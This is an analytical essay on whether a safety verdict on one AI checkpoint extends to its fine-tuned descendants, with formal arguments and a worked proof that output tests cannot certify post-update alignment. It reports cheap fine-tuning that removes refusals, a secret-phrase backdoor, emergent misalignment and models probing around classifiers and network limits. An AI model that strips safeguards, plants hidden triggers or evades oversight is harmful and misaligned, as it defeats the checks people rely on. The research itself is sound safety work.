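# Certifying the models reachable from a verified checkpoint

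## Checkpoints, weights and the ways they are changed

Certifying the models reachable from a verified checkpoint is an open problem in AI safety. An examiner tests one AI model and judges it acceptable. Other people can then change it, often at very small cost, into a model the examiner has never seen. The problem is to work out whether the original judgement covers only the tested model or also some set of the models that people can make from it. If it covers a set, someone has to define that set and find a proof or measurement that covers every model in it.

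The models discussed here are mostly large language models. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a passage of text and gives a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. A program generates text by drawing one of these, adding it to the passage and running the function again. Two models of the same design differ only in their weights, the numbers by which the function multiplies its input. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights, and *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of the file that stores them as 350 gigabytes.

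A checkpoint is a fixed, saved set of these numbers. Developers save many checkpoints during training. The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic released with its model Claude Opus 5 calls them "snapshots".

### Gradient steps, fine-tuning and adapters

Training starts from a measure of error, the loss. For a language model the usual loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the desired text. It is zero when the model was certain of that text and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Calculus then yields, for every weight at once, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved a little. The list of these rates is the gradient, and a gradient step moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

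$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $L$ is the average loss over a small batch of examples, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step length. (The methods in common use also rescale the step for each weight.) A developer first takes a vast number of steps on general text (pretraining), then further steps on examples and ratings of good conduct (post-training). Refusals of dangerous requests come mostly from post-training. Earlier training enters the formula only through the current weights, and the formula has no term that preserves earlier refusals unless the trainer adds one.

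Fine-tuning continues training from a finished checkpoint, usually on a small dataset. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the result as $\theta + \Delta\theta$, the original weights plus an update that makes the desired answers as likely as possible. Any model made by changing a checkpoint is a descendant of that checkpoint. Most questions about a descendant are about how big $\Delta\theta$ is, who chose it, and how it affects the model's behaviour.

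Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so each new version of GPT-3 would need another 350 gigabytes of storage. Hu and colleagues, at Microsoft, found a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. The weights of a language model sit in large tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Only $A$ and $B$ change in training. The rank $r$ can be tiny. A GPT-3 matrix of 12,288 by 12,288 holds about 151 million weights, while $A$ and $B$ together hold 98,304 when $r = 4$. $B$ starts as all zeros, so training begins at exactly the original model. For GPT-3, the file that a user must save for each new version shrank to 35 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of the original size, and training took 350 gigabytes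 of memory instead of 1.2 terabytes.

After training, the user can add $BA$ to $W_0$ to get an ordinary model of the original size. A small $r$ restricts which changes are possible, and LoRA approaches the full range of fine-tuning only as $r$ grows. But Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on several models. A very large model can therefore differ from its parent by a file the size of a few photographs.

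People can also change weights with little or no training, by rounding them (quantization), deleting some (pruning), averaging two models (merging) or overwriting chosen ones (editing).

### What an alignment verdict covers

An alignment verdict is a judgement, after examination, that a model behaves acceptably or has acceptable goals. An examiner can support a claim about behaviour by sending the model a few hundred harmful requests and counting the refusals. A claim about goals is much stronger, because goals concern what the model would do in situations nobody has tried, and the examiner has to infer them.

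Anthropic's verdicts are among the more elaborate. In July 2026 it rated the overall alignment risk for Claude Opus 5 "very low". Much of the evidence comes from the model's outputs, through an automated audit of its behaviour, reports from pilot users, monitoring of use inside the company, and tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The monitoring found attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, attempts at illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered. Anthropic also reviewed the training data and analysed the model's internals (the numbers inside the network as it runs). It reports the analysis of internals when discussing how reliable the assessment is. Unless Anthropic states otherwise, all of this testing concerns the final snapshot with its safeguards on.

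Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the reasoning behind such a rating as a chain of numbered claims about named "covered models". These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that pervades their conduct and that nobody has noticed. The company bases the last claim on four grounds: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the particular processes that produced the covered models, and the alignment assessment itself.

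The third ground is an argument from how the weights came about, so if somebody trained one of these models further, it would no longer cover the resulting model's whole history. Anthropic does not carry a verdict over from one release to the next without checking. It ran new evaluations when it upgraded Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer model, dated 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". But Anthropic also relies on comparisons between models. The July verdict on Opus 5 rested partly on an earlier verdict on another model, Claude Fable 5, together with the finding that Opus 5 showed no new worrying properties.

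That developer has every opportunity to test again. Elsewhere, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) observe in *TamperBench* that evaluations often cover only the original model, which they warn can make safeguards look stronger than they are.

### Who changes the weights afterwards

The developer is usually the first to change a checkpoint's weights. It continues training to fix a fault or add a skill, and the change can go wrong even when no one intends harm. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind much of ChatGPT at the time, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses the episode to show what a company can do while it alone holds the weights.

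Some customers want a model that does one job well. Further training on examples of a task usually makes a general model more accurate and reliable at it. The customer does not need the weights for this. Several companies have offered fine-tuning through an API, an interface by which one program calls another. The customer uploads examples, the company runs the training on its own machines, and the customer gets access to the new model. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, the only training setting they could change was the number of passes over the data. A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI concludes that such interfaces bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Qi and colleagues imagine a customer who builds a tutoring chatbot for high-school students, trusts the original model's safety training and never checks whether it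 survived.

Hossain and colleagues distinguish by intent between accidental tampering, where safety erodes as a side effect, and malicious tampering, where an adversary trains the model specifically to remove its safeguards.

All of these people produce weights of the form $\theta + \Delta\theta$, but they choose $\Delta\theta$ differently. A customer chooses it for reasons unrelated to safety, so a finding that nearly all descendants of some kind stay safe would be reassuring about customers. It would offer almost no reassurance about an adversary, who looks for the exceptions. A verdict that extends to descendants has to specify which of these people it covers.

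### When the weights are public

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the checkpoint for anyone to download. Casper and colleagues note that the developer can then no longer recall the model. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update, but it cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. The developer also cannot monitor how people use the model, check who they are, cut off abusers or limit modification. Users can choose not to run any filter shipped with the weights, because it is a separate program.

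Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They also hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can at most make this difficult, a property known as tamper resistance. They do not oppose open release, which they credit with spreading research and power more widely, and they cite the independent safety work that followed the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

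### Ten examples

An October 2023 study by Qi and colleagues made it widely known how cheaply a model can be changed. It used two models that are now outdated: GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model that the researchers could access only through the company's fine-tuning service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. Both had been through extensive safety training.

To measure the damage, the researchers gathered 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies forbid. They gave each model these instructions before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. None of the test instructions appeared in the training examples.

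| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

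The starting rates vary because each dataset had its own system prompt, which stayed the same before and after fine-tuning. The run with ten harmful examples cost under 20 US cents on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps on Llama. OpenAI's screening of training data flagged none of the harmful examples. A different set of ten examples, with no toxic content, raised the rate from 0% to 87.3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and to as much as 72.1% on Llama.

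The results in the lower rows of the table are in a way more troubling, because nobody was trying to do harm, but they are also less certain. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from fine-tuning four newer models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on harmless tasks. After training on school mathematics problems, the share of harmful answers from the 4-billion-weight Qwen model fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. After training on multiple-choice science questions, it rose to 48.7%, but much of that rise was measurement error, because the model had started answering everything with a single letter and the automatic judge marked many of these letters as unsafe. Harmless fine-tuning can therefore weaken safeguards, but whether it does depends on the model, the data and the judge.

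Deliberately removing a model's safeguards is still as effective as it was. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including several that were specially hardened. Every model had at least one tampered version that scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability.

All of these figures measure whether a model answers requests it should refuse, not what its goals are. If a few gradient steps can undo a trained refusal, perhaps they can also undo whatever makes a model's goals acceptable, but that is an inference, and training could embed one more deeply than the other.

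Every model derived from the checkpoint could be examined afresh. A company that hosts its customers' fine-tuned models can do that, and it can also mix safety examples into their fine-tuning data. In the study by Qi and colleagues, adding safety examples cut the harmfulness rate after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. To test whether a fresh examination would catch a determined customer, they also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when a secret phrase accompanied them. The model scored 4.2% on the ordinary test, which an auditor might well pass, but 63.3% when the phrase was included. When weights are published, no hosting company can examine each fine-tuned model.

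Much therefore depends on the one examination that does take place. On the narrowest reading, its verdict covers only the exact file tested and lapses at the first gradient step. On the widest reading, it covers anything that anyone can make from that file. For refusals, a training run costing less than 20 cents has already refuted the widest reading. Which models between these two extremes does a verdict on one checkpoint cover?

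## Whether alignment belongs to a checkpoint or to its descendants

On the checkpoint view, alignment is a fact about one set of weights, so a verdict covers only the weights examined and every descendant needs its own. The rival descendant view is that a model which a trivial change makes dangerous was never aligned in the sense that matters, however well it did in the test.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) defines both views formally. It starts with a list of forbidden pairs, each a question and an answer that the model must not give to it. A model has static alignment if it produces none of these pairs before any update. It has post-update alignment if it produces none of them after one gradient step of any length on a stated set of examples. Post-update alignment implies static alignment, because a step of length zero leaves the model unchanged, but a model can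 have static alignment without post-update alignment.

Some evidence favours the view that alignment belongs to a checkpoint. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares fine-tuned versions of two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, with the originals. The fine-tuned versions were riskier on average in many categories of conduct, even though the training tasks were not necessarily harmful, but they were safer on copyright. Because the changes varied so much in size and even direction, the paper recommends evaluating each fine-tuned model separately in each category. If descendants vary this much, certifying the parent is not enough to certify each of them.

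### The argument for the descendant view

The same scatter can support the opposite conclusion:

1. People use the verdict on a checkpoint to decide whether a model is fit for use.
2. The model that people then use will be a descendant of that checkpoint.
3. Descendants can differ from the checkpoint in the very property that the examiner judged, and they cost little to make.
4. So a verdict on the checkpoint alone does not license use.

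People rely on verdicts to permit use. The nearest thing to a formal licence is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This definition is hard to apply to frontier AI because it depends on context. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that traditional safety engineers judge a self-driving vehicle for particular roads, speed limits and weather. People who work on frontier AI usually judge a model apart from any application, knowing that others can train it further.

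Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this much further in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. Their best example is the phishing email, which is an ordinary email with a malicious link. The model that writes the text has no access to the page behind the link, so the only way to make it refuse phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any email. If the safety of a use depends on facts outside the model, no verdict on a checkpoint's weights can establish that a use is safe, whether or not the verdict extends to the checkpoint's descendants.

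I would not accept this for every kind of verdict, and neither do they.

Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they hold that its argument applies less strongly to failures such as accidents. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. That seems right, and the objection is weakest for goals, since a model disposed to sabotage its overseers would be dangerous in a great many contexts. So the licensing premise holds in a weaker form, in which a verdict on the weights is one of several grounds for deciding whether to use the model.

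The premise that people will use a descendant is true only of some uses. Someone who types into a hosted chatbot usually gets a checkpoint that the company has examined and runs behind its own filters. The premise holds for customers who fine-tune, for much of the use of open-weight models, and, over a longer period, for developers, who often build the next model by training the current one further. The conclusion therefore applies only to those uses.

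The evidence that a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken refusals is close to conclusive, since ten examples were enough to do it in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning can also cause misalignment when the examples are good. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on samples that each showed the right behaviour for their own setting. Misaligned answers about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%, and those about privacy rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. The models had applied a behaviour learned in one setting to another where it was wrong, so a customer who checks every training example can still end up with a worse model.

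Even if all three premises hold, a defender of the checkpoint view can accept the conclusion. She would say that a verdict on one model doesn't apply to another, so someone should examine the descendant before anyone uses it. The argument counts only against extending a verdict to models nobody has examined. The two views give different advice only when someone has to decide before the descendants exist, or when nobody will be able to examine them.

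### Emergent misalignment and the step from refusals to goals

Most of the evidence that descendants can be made to differ with little effort is about refusals. Bakman and colleagues also cover honesty and privacy, but they still define alignment by forbidden answers. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats alignment as a set of separate skills and measures each by the probability that the model gives to ideal responses. Neither paper measures what a system would try to achieve, so the inference that goals are also fragile still needs support.

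Better evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task leads to bad behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests paired with insecure code. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some answers advocated eradicating humanity.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and tested for it in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 user questions in each domain, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Then they fine-tuned GPT-4o on either the correct or the incorrect answers and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts, counting a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical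 acts. Training on incorrect answers produced broad misalignment in every domain, and training on correct ones did not. For example, when a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained only on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

Refusals and dispositions turned out to be partly separate, in that a model can lack refusals without being broadly malicious. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, that version scored 7% for misalignment, all of it in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became broadly misaligned, about as badly as the safety-trained version had.

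A model can also become malicious through fine-tuning while its refusal rate barely changes. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. It began to give harmful answers to innocent questions, but its results on a standard test of harmful requests did not change strongly. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets each. No model's average refusal rate moved by more than about six percentage points, although several models became much worse in other ways.

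The fragility or robustness of a model's refusals therefore doesn't show whether its goals are fragile or robust. Emergent misalignment directly supports the premise that a small amount of further training can change a model's dispositions.

How much support it gives is in dispute. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the original result in GPT-4o but found it much less often in open-weight models. They trained each of twelve models separately on insecure code and on secure code, and counted only the difference, to exclude any damage that fine-tuning does in general. They ran everything with two random seeds, and only two models showed the effect both times. These were among the largest, with 235 and 671 billion weights.

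Domingues and colleagues found it more widely, using a broader set of training data and testing eight behaviours. Deception rose substantially in seven of their eight models, on average closing 33% to 64% of the gap between the starting rate and 100%. The starting rates were already high, at 46% to 70%, so the increases were smaller in percentage points than they look on this measure. The eighth model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed on any of the behaviours. The researchers suspect that its unusual design is the reason, because their LoRA adapter reached the attention layers (which combine information from different parts of the text) in only 16 of its 64 blocks. The two studies are more consistent than they seem, because in the study by Domingues and colleagues, insecure code, the only dataset in Schreiber and Goldstein's main experiment, also produced no misaligned answers to Betley's original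 eight questions.

Wang and colleagues traced the misalignment that follows fine-tuning on bad advice to components of the model's internal activity that look like characters. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious people. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. They suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining and that fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies the ones that fit the examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) similarly reports that blocking a small set of such internal directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero. None of these results measures goals directly.

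A model that plays a villain in reply to a question about money may have no aim that would persist through a week of work. The closest thing to evidence about conduct comes from models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on real coding tasks. These scored 0% on the 44 prompts but showed more deception and sabotage of oversight in other tests. A small amount of training can thus change how a model is disposed to behave well beyond the training task. It is still an inference that so little training can also change a capable system's long-term goals.

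### Re-examination, responsibility and emptiness

A developer who keeps the weights can give every descendant its own verdict and repair some of the problems it finds. Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o model that insecure code had misaligned, this time on secure code, and 35 small gradient steps removed almost all of the misalignment. Rao and colleagues are more doubtful. They saw a similarly quick recovery, but their safe examples were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, they could misalign the repaired model again.

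Re-examination can also miss changes in a model. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad data into good, the toxic persona component became noticeably more active with only 5% of the examples bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. A thorough alignment assessment also takes a team of specialists, whereas a fine-tuning run can cost less than a dollar.

Re-examination is hardly an option after an open release. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), recommends testing for worst-case misuse before release, including by deliberately retraining the model to cause harm. This in effect applies the descendant view, because the examiner makes some of the worst descendants and judges the checkpoint by them.

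Another reply is that whoever modifies a model is responsible for the result. A criminal who trains the refusals out of a model is to blame for doing so, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights still needs to know what is likely to happen. Blame is also harder to assign when the modifier meant no harm, like the customer who builds a tutoring chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call responsibility for misuse "extremely messy", think developers have a moral responsibility, separate from any legal one, to bear some of the costs because they collect the profits.

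The descendant view counts a model as aligned only if all its descendants are. The most serious objection is that no model would then qualify, because with enough training any model can become nearly any other model of the same design. The word "aligned" would no longer distinguish a careful developer's model from a careless one's. Casper and colleagues' claim that enough fine-tuning undoes the safeguards of any model supports this objection.

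The objection succeeds against the descendant view as first stated, and the only reply is to set a budget for changes to the checkpoint. Bakman and colleagues allow one step on one fixed dataset. Others could limit the number of examples, the money spent or the distance between weights. The question then becomes whether every descendant within the budget stays acceptable, and some models will pass and others fail. The two views are the ends of a scale, since a budget of zero gives the checkpoint view and an unlimited budget gives the version of the descendant view that no model satisfies.

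### Hard cases

Bakman and colleagues built a model that challenges the view that alignment belongs to a checkpoint. They trained a small Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but to answer them after a single gradient step on 32 harmless examples. That step reduced the model's rate of safe answers on a standard set of requests from 95.4% to 8.5%. For an ordinary copy of the same Llama model, the rate went from 97.5% to 97.3%.

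On the checkpoint view, both models were aligned before the step and only one was aligned after it. That is consistent, but it leaves out a difference that customers would want to know about. The descendant view with a budget of one step correctly attributes this difference to the original weights. Bakman and colleagues also prove that outputs alone may not reveal it, though they do not claim that such models arise in ordinary training.

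Suppose instead that a company runs an examined model behind filters, and a thief copies the weights. These are the weights the examiner approved, so on the checkpoint view the verdict still holds. But the thief will not run the filters, and he can remove the refusals for a few dollars. How worried the company should have been depends partly on the likelihood of theft, which depends on its security and not on the weights. It also depends on how cheaply a thief can adapt the weights for harmful use, which is a question about descendants. A verdict on hosted use should therefore include the assumption that the company keeps sole control of the weights.

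A thief wants a model that does what he tells it, so he would search for the descendant that refuses least, but he has no obvious reason to give the model goals of its own. He might do so by accident, as emergent misalignment shows, but he would not be searching for the descendant with the worst goals.

When the developer continues with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the checkpoint view looks practical, since the same company can examine the result. But the company doesn't know in advance whether the good behaviour will last. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) lists as an open question whether alignment survives later reinforcement learning aimed at capability. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding a reasoning model for bad advice made it broadly misaligned, although a reward carries far less information than a written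 example. More training can also improve alignment. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), a run that devoted 5% of its training data to alignment did so while matching or beating an equally long ordinary run on every capability test, for example 30.5% against 23.4% on a hard programming benchmark.

However, examining only the result of training leaves a gap. In reinforcement learning the model has to act to learn, so a long run produces intermediate checkpoints that act before anyone has judged them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen its safeguards, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing. That incident happened in testing, not in training,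 but the pause shows that a developer can need confidence in descendants it has not made yet.

The awkward case for the descendant view is a network with random weights. It produces gibberish, so it passes any test for forbidden answers, but with enough training it could become anything, including something very dangerous. Calling it a hazard for that reason would be absurd. Limiting the training budget avoids this problem, because training a dangerous model from random weights costs as much as building one from nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists, explains why the cost matters. Publishing random weights saves an attacker nothing, while publishing a capable model whose refusals can be removed for 20 cents saves him the whole cost of pretraining. The random network also shows that harmlessness is weaker than alignment,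 since it is harmless but has no goals to approve of.

### Alignment as a matter of degree

These cases point to an intermediate view, on which a checkpoint is more aligned the more change its alignment survives. It keeps the checkpoint view's correct claim that alignment belongs to the checkpoint. How a checkpoint would respond to a given course of training is a fact about that checkpoint, just as a glass's fragility is a fact about the glass, even though it concerns what would happen if someone dropped it.

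A model's alignment after fine-tuning may be partly predictable before that training starts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded the activity inside models as they read test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning. From those recordings alone, the researchers could predict how well aligned the models' answers to those questions would be after fine-tuning.

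Schreiber and Goldstein's work suggests a way to measure the degree. They saved a checkpoint every few steps of a 40-step run and looked for the last one with no significant misalignment. This was step 8 for the largest DeepSeek model, and step 24 or step 12 for the largest Qwen model, depending on the random seed. On average the models had learned 93% of the coding task by then, so a customer who stopped early would have kept most of the benefit.

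Models that started out better aligned also lost more alignment in training (a correlation of −0.60), though the researchers caution that this may only reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. If the pattern holds up, a good alignment score today is a poor guide to how well the good behaviour will survive further changes to the model, and could even indicate that more of it will be lost.

However, a single number will not capture the degree. The fragile Llama model whose alignment collapsed after one training step on general instructions gave safe answers to 92.3% of the same requests after one step on school mathematics problems, so any measure has to specify the kind of change.

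### Three claims a verdict could make

Once a verdict names the kind and amount of change, there are still different things it could assert. The strongest is universal: every descendant within the budget is safe. One counterexample refutes it. A weaker claim is that typical descendants are safe, meaning that if one picks at random from the models that people actually make, the chance of an unsafe one is below some small figure. The remaining possibility is a claim about cost, that reaching an unsafe descendant takes at least a certain effort. Write $c(\theta \to \theta')$ for the effort needed to turn checkpoint $\theta$ into descendant $\theta'$. The recovery cost is then

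$$R(\theta) = \min \{\, c(\theta \to \theta') : \theta' \text{ is unsafe} \,\}$$

The universal claim, that every descendant within budget $B$ is safe, is equivalent to saying that $R(\theta)$ is greater than $B$. It fixes the budget beforehand and has a yes-or-no answer, whereas the cost claim leaves the value of $R(\theta)$ to be determined.

Schreiber and Goldstein's result, that ten of twelve open models did not reliably become misaligned, supports a claim about typical descendants when ordinary customers make the modifications, but not when adversaries do. Even among customers, the claim depends on who modifies the model, so a figure that was right for one year's customers could be wrong for the next year's. Even a small chance that a descendant is unsafe adds up over thousands of descendants. If one in a thousand is unsafe and people make ten thousand, about ten will be unsafe.

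A developer openly releasing a dangerous model therefore needs a claim that covers every descendant reachable within a large budget, or equivalently a high recovery cost. For a hosted fine-tuning service, a claim about typical descendants plus a fresh test of each model may be enough to guard against accidents, but not against a customer who hides a trigger. Nobody has good figures for any of the three when the property being certified is a model's goals. The closest evidence comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, which measure only models' answers to questions.

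The available figures for recovery cost are also all upper bounds. An attack that works for 20 cents shows that recovery costs at most 20 cents. A failed attack doesn't establish a lower bound, because somebody may find a cheaper one that works. To establish one, an examiner has to rule out every method within the budget, including those nobody has tried.

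## Why testing outputs cannot show how a model will respond to training

Any lower bound on recovery cost is a claim about a checkpoint's descendants, which may not exist yet, but most of the evidence examiners collect is the checkpoint's own answers to questions. In a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Bakman and colleagues proved that answers alone cannot support such a claim, even for a single gradient step on a single dataset, and even if the examiner could ask the model every possible question.

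### Two definitions and a theorem

Write $f_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$. In symbols, static alignment means that

$$f_\theta(x) \neq y \quad \text{for every forbidden pair } (x, y)$$

Post-update alignment requires the same of the weights after one gradient step on a dataset $V$, $\theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta; V)$, for every step length $\alpha \geq 0$.

The list can contain anything that can be written as a question and an answer, such as instructions for a bomb or a private fact. The dataset can be as harmless as one worked mathematics problem. Bakman and colleagues regard surviving one step as a minimum requirement, since a model that fails after one step is unlikely to survive a full fine-tuning run. The condition is still strict, because it covers steps of any length and a long enough step will wreck almost any network. They argue that a very long step may make a model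 useless but should not teach it to do things it previously avoided.

Their first theorem holds, under mild conditions, for any non-empty list and any non-empty dataset. It has two parts:

1. Static alignment does not imply post-update alignment.
2. No test of outputs can certify post-update alignment, even with unlimited questions.

The second part follows if there are two models that give the same answer to every possible question, only one of which stays acceptable after the training step. An examiner who sees only the answers must give both models the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them.

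A more familiar worry about testing is that a model may behave differently on questions nobody asked, for example because it can tell a test from real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) is about this problem in "black-box" tests, which look only at outputs. Asking more questions, or better disguised ones, should at least help with it, but asking more questions does not help at all with the problem that Bakman and colleagues identified.

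### The smallest example

It is easy to find two models that agree on every input but respond differently to training. For example, consider two models that each have only two weights and compute $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$. In the first, both weights are 1. In the second, $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. The product is 1 in both cases, so the models agree on every input.

Both models then take one training step of size 0.01 on a single example, $x = 1$ with desired output 2, using half the squared error as the loss. Both output 1, so both have an error of −1. By the chain rule, the gradient for each weight is the error times the input times the *other* weight.

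| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights $w_1$, $w_2$ | 1, 1 | 10, 0.1 |
| Output at $x = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Gradients for $w_1$, $w_2$ | −1, −1 | −0.1, −10 |
| Weights after the step | 1.01, 1.01 | 10.001, 0.2 |
| Output after the step | 1.02 | 2.00 |

The first model has barely moved and the second has reached the target. If the weights are $c$ and $1/c$, the output after a step of size $\eta$ is $1 + \eta(c^2 + 1/c^2) + \eta^2$, so by choosing $c$ one can make the response as large as one likes without changing a single answer beforehand. A change of weights that leaves every output the same is a reparameterization. (The two sets of weights are also about 9 apart in ordinary distance, although they define the same function, so distance between weights is an unreliable guide to difference between models.)

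This example shows how the gradient can differ, but it does not prove the theorem. The second model moved to 2 because the target in the training example was 2. A hidden fault requires two models that compute the same function, where training on one question changes the answer to another question in only one of the models. A network with a single hidden unit (an intermediate number between its layers) can show this change. Adding a second hidden unit allows another version of the same function to keep the other answer unchanged.

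Suppose each question is a pair of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$, where question A is $(1, 0)$ and question B is $(0, 1)$. One network copies $x_1$ into its first hidden unit and $x_2$ into its second, and outputs their sum. Another puts $10x_1 + 10x_2$ in its first hidden unit and $x_2$ in its second, and outputs 0.1 times the first plus 0 times the second. Both networks output $x_1 + x_2$ for every question, so both answer 1 to A and B.

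The same training step as before, on question A only with target 2, raises the answer to A to 1.03 in the network with separate units. The answer to B stays at exactly 1, whatever the step size. In the network with the shared unit, both answers rise to 2.00. If 2 is the forbidden answer to B, only the network with separate units has post-update alignment for this training data, and no one can tell which network that is by asking them questions before the step.

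### The general proof

Bakman and colleagues do the same with matrices. They write the last linear layer of a network as a product $W_2 W_1$, then insert an invertible matrix $A$ (one whose effect another matrix, $A^{-1}$, exactly undoes):

$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 A)(A^{-1} W_1)$$

The two inserted matrices cancel, so every output stays the same. After a step of size $\eta$ they no longer cancel. With $S = AA^\top$, the answer to a question $x_0$ changes by

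$$\eta^2 K - \eta\,\big(p\, u^\top S\, u + a^\top S^{-1} b\big)$$

Here $u$ is $W_2$ written as a column, and $b$ lists the values of the original network's hidden units for $x_0$. The vector $a$ is the sum of the hidden-unit values over all the training inputs, each weighted by the model's error on that input. The numbers $p$ and $K$ do not depend on $A$. The matrix $S$ appears in one term and its inverse in another, and whoever chose $A$ determined both. The rest of the proof shows that for any forbidden answer $\tau$, some matrix $A$ makes the new answer exactly $\tau$. The mild conditions exclude special cases, such as a dataset that the model already fits perfectly, where the gradient is zero and the weights do not change.

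Bakman and colleagues' second theorem shows that the number of forbidden pairs a model produces after the step can grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters. They state in their short summary that, with $h$ hidden units, one update can bring out any chosen set of up to $h - 1$ forbidden pairs. Each pair adds one equation that $A$ has to satisfy, and each hidden unit adds one unknown, so a solution always exists if the layer is wide enough. A layer with 4,096 hidden units, for instance, could hide 4,095 pairs.

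An "answer" in these proofs is a single number, whereas a harmful reply from a language model is hundreds of words long. The proofs also cover only plain gradient descent on squared error, applied to the last two layers of a simple network that approximates the original model, with all earlier layers frozen. Bakman and colleagues say that the construction extends to other loss functions, but the theorem still does not directly cover a commercial language model trained with other methods.

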